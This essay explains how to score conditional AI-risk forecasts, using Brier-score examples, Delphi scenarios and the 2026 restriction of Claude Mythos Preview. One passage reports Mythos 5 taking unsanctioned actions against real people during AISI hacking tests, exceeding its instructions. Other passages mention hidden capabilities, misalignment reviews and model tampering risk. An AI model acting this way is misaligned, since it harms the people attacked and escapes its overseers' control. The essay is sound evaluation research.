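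Suppose a new model has a 40% chance of causing serious harm within a year if its developer releases it to everyone, and a 5% chance if the developer restricts access. An evaluator publishes the 40% figure, which makes restriction 90% likely. The overall chance of harm is then:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085

The developer restricts access and the year passes without harm. The evaluator's 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A bystander who foresaw the developer's reaction and forecast 8.5% gets 0.007. But the developer needed the 40% figure to make its decision, and might have released the model to everyone if it had heard only 8.5%. Scoring many such models would seem to strengthen the wrong conclusion that the evaluator's forecasts are less useful, because the evaluator's average score would settle at about 0.177 and the bystander's at about 0.078.

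A year without harm is also weak evidence against the evaluator. Suppose a sceptic thinks the chance of harm is 2% whatever the developer does, and a reader initially thinks the evaluator and the sceptic are equally likely to be right.

| Developer's decision | Chance of a quiet year if the evaluator is right | If the sceptic is right | Reader's belief in the evaluator after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
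| Restrict access | 95% | 98% | 49% |
| Release to everyone | 60% | 98% | 38% |

If the years were independent, five quiet years after an open release would put the odds at better than ten to one in the sceptic's favour. With restricted access, it would take about 74 quiet years to reach the same odds.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative predictions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) counts such a forecast as correct if it matches the chance of the event once people have reacted to it. Sometimes no forecast can meet that standard. The paper's example is a forecast of rising COVID-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise.

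The same can happen with a restriction on a model. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of restricting the model if the published risk is 20% or more, and a 10% chance if it is lower. Publishing a forecast of 20% or more makes the true risk 8.5%, and publishing a lower one makes it 36.5%, so no forecast can match the risk that results from publishing it. An evaluator who wanted the best expected Brier score would publish exactly 20%, the lowest forecast that makes a restriction likely, even though the risk isn't 20% with or without the restriction.

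A conditional forecast avoids this by giving a separate probability for each decision, such as 40% with open release and 5% with restricted access. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast has a correct answer if it affects the outcome only through the decision.

That condition can fail for AI. A public warning might also alert criminals to what a model can do, or persuade banks to fix their software whether or not anyone restricts the model. The evaluator would then have to include those reactions in the conditions. Forecasters could instead cover periods too short for anyone to react, as some COVID-19 researchers did, but such short forecasts are little use for a danger that takes years to develop.

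### The decision nobody took

If the developer restricts access and nothing happens, a scorer can grade the 5% forecast for restricted access, which gets a Brier score of 0.0025, but not the 40% forecast for open release. A rival who said 99% for open release and 5% for restricted access would get the same score, despite greatly exaggerating the danger. Prediction markets have the same problem. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they have to refund bets on a conditional question when the condition doesn't come true.

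Even a forecast that gets scored may not show whether a decision causes the outcome. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, so a "yes" doesn't mean that voting for them harms it. Likewise, if governments restrict only the most dangerous models, those models may still cause more harm than the unrestricted ones. Suppose restriction cuts each one's risk from 40% to 5%, while harmless-looking models on open release each have a 1% risk. Someone who compared only the two groups would conclude that restriction makes models five times as dangerous.

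According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the outcomes of both decisions. The tests may show how much harder conditional questions are than ordinary ones, but researchers can't replay real events, such as those of 2026, with a different model released.

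### Why ordinary scoring rules fail

Conditional forecasts also give evaluators a reason to influence the decision. In the example, an honest evaluator's expected Brier score is 0.24 if the developer releases the model to everyone and 0.0475 if it restricts access, because a 5% risk is easier to predict than a 40% one. The evaluator can therefore improve their expected score by forecasting a 99% risk for open release to make restriction more likely, since that forecast is never scored if the developer restricts access.

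The score can also give an evaluator an incentive to steer the developer towards the more dangerous option. Suppose harm is 97% likely with open release and 40% likely with restricted access. Open release is more predictable, so its expected penalty is 0.03, compared with 0.24 for restricted access. An evaluator who cared only about the score could claim that the risk is 97% either way, so that the developer would see no reason to restrict access.

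Boeken and colleagues prove that for any ordinary scoring rule, such as the Brier or log score, some ways of turning forecasts into decisions reward a false forecast more than a correct one, even for the decision that the developer does take. A scorer therefore can't rely on a rule being proper without knowing how people will act on the forecasts, although the theorem doesn't imply that every decision process rewards dishonesty.

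One solution is to reward evaluators according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. Suppose harm costs $100 million and restricting access costs $10 million. If the chance of harm is 40% with open release and 5% with restriction, the expected costs are $40 million and $15 million. An evaluator paid to keep costs down therefore wants the developer to restrict access, and honest forecasts will achieve that. But any forecast above 15% for open release leads to the same decision, so an evaluator earns the same reward for forecasting 16% or 99%. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small, strictly proper score can make evaluators report the correct probability for the chosen option, provided the scorer knows the smallest difference in value between any two options. If the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can guarantee an honest forecast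 for the rejected option.

Their other solution needs repeated cases. For each decision, the scorer compares the forecast f with the share o of n cases that ended in harm, and removes the part of the penalty that comes from the outcome being hard to predict:

(o − f)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1)

If four of ten openly released models caused harm, a forecast of 40% scores −0.03 and a forecast of 99% scores 0.32. Slightly negative scores are normal because the formula is right only on average. With this formula, evaluators no longer gain by steering a developer towards the more predictable option. However, it needs at least two comparable cases for each decision the developer makes, and those may never exist for a catastrophe.

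### Finding evidence about the other decision

The most reliable way to learn about both options is to choose between them by lottery. If the developer restricts access with a known probability, the scorer can divide each penalty by the probability of the decision that occurred. With a 10% chance of open release, any penalty after an open release is multiplied by ten, which exactly offsets the rarity of that decision. With this weighting, the honest evaluator's expected penalty is 0.2875, compared with 0.6356 for the rival who said 99%. Boeken and colleagues prove that this method, which earlier researchers proposed, keeps a proper scoring rule proper as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

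Nobody should release a potentially catastrophic model by lottery. Cutting the chance of open release to 1% would make the lottery less reckless, but the scorer would then see only one open release per 100 warnings on average. Lotteries make more sense for smaller decisions. If a company can't give every applicant early access to a model for checking their own software, it could choose applicants by lottery, then compare how many break-ins the winners and losers suffer.

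Without a lottery, scorers can compare places or models that happened to have different safeguards. Suppose a warning leads 1,000 firms to fix their software at once, while another 1,000 wait three months. Attackers break into 2% of the firms that acted at once and 8% of those that waited. The second rate is four times the first, but if the firms that waited already suffered twice as many break-ins before the warning, the better estimate is that acting at once halved the rate. The comparison would exaggerate the benefit if attackers switched from protected firms to unprotected ones, and understate it if the early fixes also protected the firms that waited.

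A scorer can also grade the steps that lead to harm. The 40% might be the product of an 80% chance that the model can break into well-defended systems and a 50% chance that, if it can, someone will use it to do serious damage. Restricting the model mainly affects the second figure, so testers can still check the first. If the model breaks into such systems in a realistic test, the 80% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04. The 50% remains untested, so an evaluator who understands models but misjudges criminals could do well on every testable step.

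### The two Delphi scenarios

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives a real pair of conditional forecasts. Besides the "business as usual" scenario, its experts considered one with "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. These are their estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for four of the highest-rated risks:

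| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The order of the risks depends on the scenario too. Environmental harm isn't among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with mitigations the experts put its chance of catastrophe at 12%, the same as for dangerous capabilities. A scorer who used the wrong scenario could mark the experts down for an order they didn't predict.

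By 2030, at most one scenario for each risk can be checked against what happened. A strict judge could say that business as usual ended in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, because that was a new safeguard, though a more lenient judge might count such restrictions as existing practice. The mitigation scenario looks closer to what is happening, but Saeri and colleagues described it only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. If governments act late or half-heartedly, events may match neither scenario.

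The judges should decide separately for each risk which scenario applies, since governments may do a lot about cyberattacks and little about inequality. The judges should also decide before they look at the harm. Otherwise they may treat a catastrophe as proof that the mitigations were inadequate, and score only the higher forecast.

Even if it were clear which scenario applied, the outcome wouldn't be very informative. Dangerous capabilities had a 78.5% chance of causing no catastrophe under one forecast and an 88% chance under the other. The experts estimated that mitigation would lower the chance of catastrophe by about ten points, but nobody can test that estimate because nobody can observe both scenarios. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the larger reductions may partly reflect higher starting points, which left more room to fall, so the drop is an imperfect measure of how well the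 experts think mitigation would work.

### Whether the Mythos warning was right

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview also meant that nobody would see what an unrestricted release would have done. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and launched Project Glasswing at the same time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how the project limited access to a few major technology companies. These companies used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic's claim about the model's ability could still be tested under the restriction.

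The evidence on ability mostly favours Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put the version given to Glasswing partners about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These benchmarks mainly measured exploit development, the process of turning a known weakness into a working attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found an improvement over earlier models, especially in multi-stage simulated attacks. But AISI couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, as the reporter Tom Quinn noted.

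It is less clear how much better the model was at discovering weaknesses. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious software flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of credits for using the model, so part of the rise may be due to more searching. Suppose the baseline was 100 flaws a month and May's figure was therefore 362. If the organisations searched three times as hard, older models would have found 300 of those flaws, assuming they kept finding flaws at the old rate.

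The software library curl is a counterexample. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and four false positives. That suggests the earlier tools had found most of what Mythos Preview could find there, though curl is one of the most heavily checked software libraries in the world. A fairer test would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget and the same unrepaired software, then compare what they find.

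The sceptics' comparison with GPT-5.5 has another weakness besides the mix-up over versions. Glasswing partners had been fixing flaws that people might otherwise have exploited with GPT-5.5, so the lack of a catastrophe after its launch is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was safe to release. The later general release of Fable 5 doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic deployed it with safeguards against hacking.

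The restriction also made the claims harder for outsiders to check. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that people couldn't evaluate the model themselves. The complaint is a reasonable objection to taking the company's word, but it isn't evidence that the model was safe.

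Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI hacking evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with its hacking safeguards off and internet access on. The result shows some of what can happen without safeguards, but without matching runs that had them on, it can't show how much harm they prevent. The incident also involved a model exceeding its instructions, whereas much of the worry about Mythos Preview was that people would use it to attack others.

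Epoch AI concludes that the Mythos models' abilities aren't just hype and that releasing them widely would probably force people to fix software much faster. Anthropic's claim about exploit development has held up well. No one knows whether an open release would have been as dangerous as the company feared, and the lack of a catastrophe under restricted access is weak evidence either way.

### Low risk for two different reasons

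Reassuring forecasts have the same problem as warnings. A model may cause no harm either because it isn't capable enough or because safeguards prevent it. Suppose a developer correctly puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. That could mean a 2% chance that the model is capable of causing one and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail if it were, or a 50% chance that it is capable and a 2% chance that they would fail. If the next model has an 80% chance of being capable and the safeguards stay the same, the risk rises to 40% in the first case and 1.6% in the second.

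Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals their developers didn't intend) throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of catastrophe. A scorer can therefore look for evidence on each claim, instead of giving Anthropic credit for all of them whenever a year passes without incident.

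Three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. On that view, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about whether the safeguards would hold against a more capable model. The researchers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

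Smaller incidents can reveal a weakness before a catastrophe does, and a scorer who waits for a catastrophe could miss this evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model might tamper with the systems of an organisation using it. The estimate went from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

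An early warning can also be correct before any harm is likely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had reported, with less confidence than before, that they had not. The lack of harm can't settle that disagreement, because models are supposed to cross an early warning threshold before they become dangerous.

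### "Our warning worked"

If scorers excuse every warning that led to safeguards, they can never mark an evaluator wrong, because a warning counts as correct if harm follows and as effective if it doesn't. Someone who warned about every new model could claim a perfect record, even if those warnings led developers to delay useful products and spend money on protection they didn't need.

Evaluators can limit this excuse by stating beforehand how well they expect the safeguards to work. An evaluator who gives each restricted model a 5% chance of causing harm should expect about one harmful case in 20. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is 36% across 20 models, which would be unremarkable, but only 0.6% across 100. No harm across 100 models would suggest that the evaluator overestimated the danger, the safeguards' weakness, or both. If the evaluator instead claims that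 restriction removes all risk, an absence of harm can never contradict the claim, so a scorer should ask for separate evidence that the safeguards are that good.

Other evidence can separate a successful defence from a false alarm much faster than waiting for harm:

| Evidence | If the warning worked | If it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests without safeguards | The model can do the dangerous task | It fails even with good tools and plenty of attempts |
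| Attempts at misuse | People try, and the safeguards stop them | Few people try, or their attempts would have failed anyway |
| Similar places with weaker safeguards | More harm, after allowing for earlier differences | About the same amount of harm |
| Timing | Harm or serious attempts fall after the safeguards begin | They were already low, or fall equally where nobody acted |

None of these is decisive alone. A model may have a dangerous capability that nobody would have used, and attackers may stay away because they know about the safeguards. But some of this evidence is far stronger than a quiet year. Suppose investigators would have an 80% chance of finding serious attacks on recently repaired flaws if the danger was real, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Finding such attacks would raise a reader's belief in the warning from 50% to 89%, and a thorough search that found none would lower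 it to 18%. In the earlier example, a quiet year under restriction lowered it only to 49%.

The scorer should first check whether anyone acted on the warning before the harm was predicted to occur. If the developer released the model as planned and nobody else added protections, the scorer can't credit safeguards for the absence of harm.
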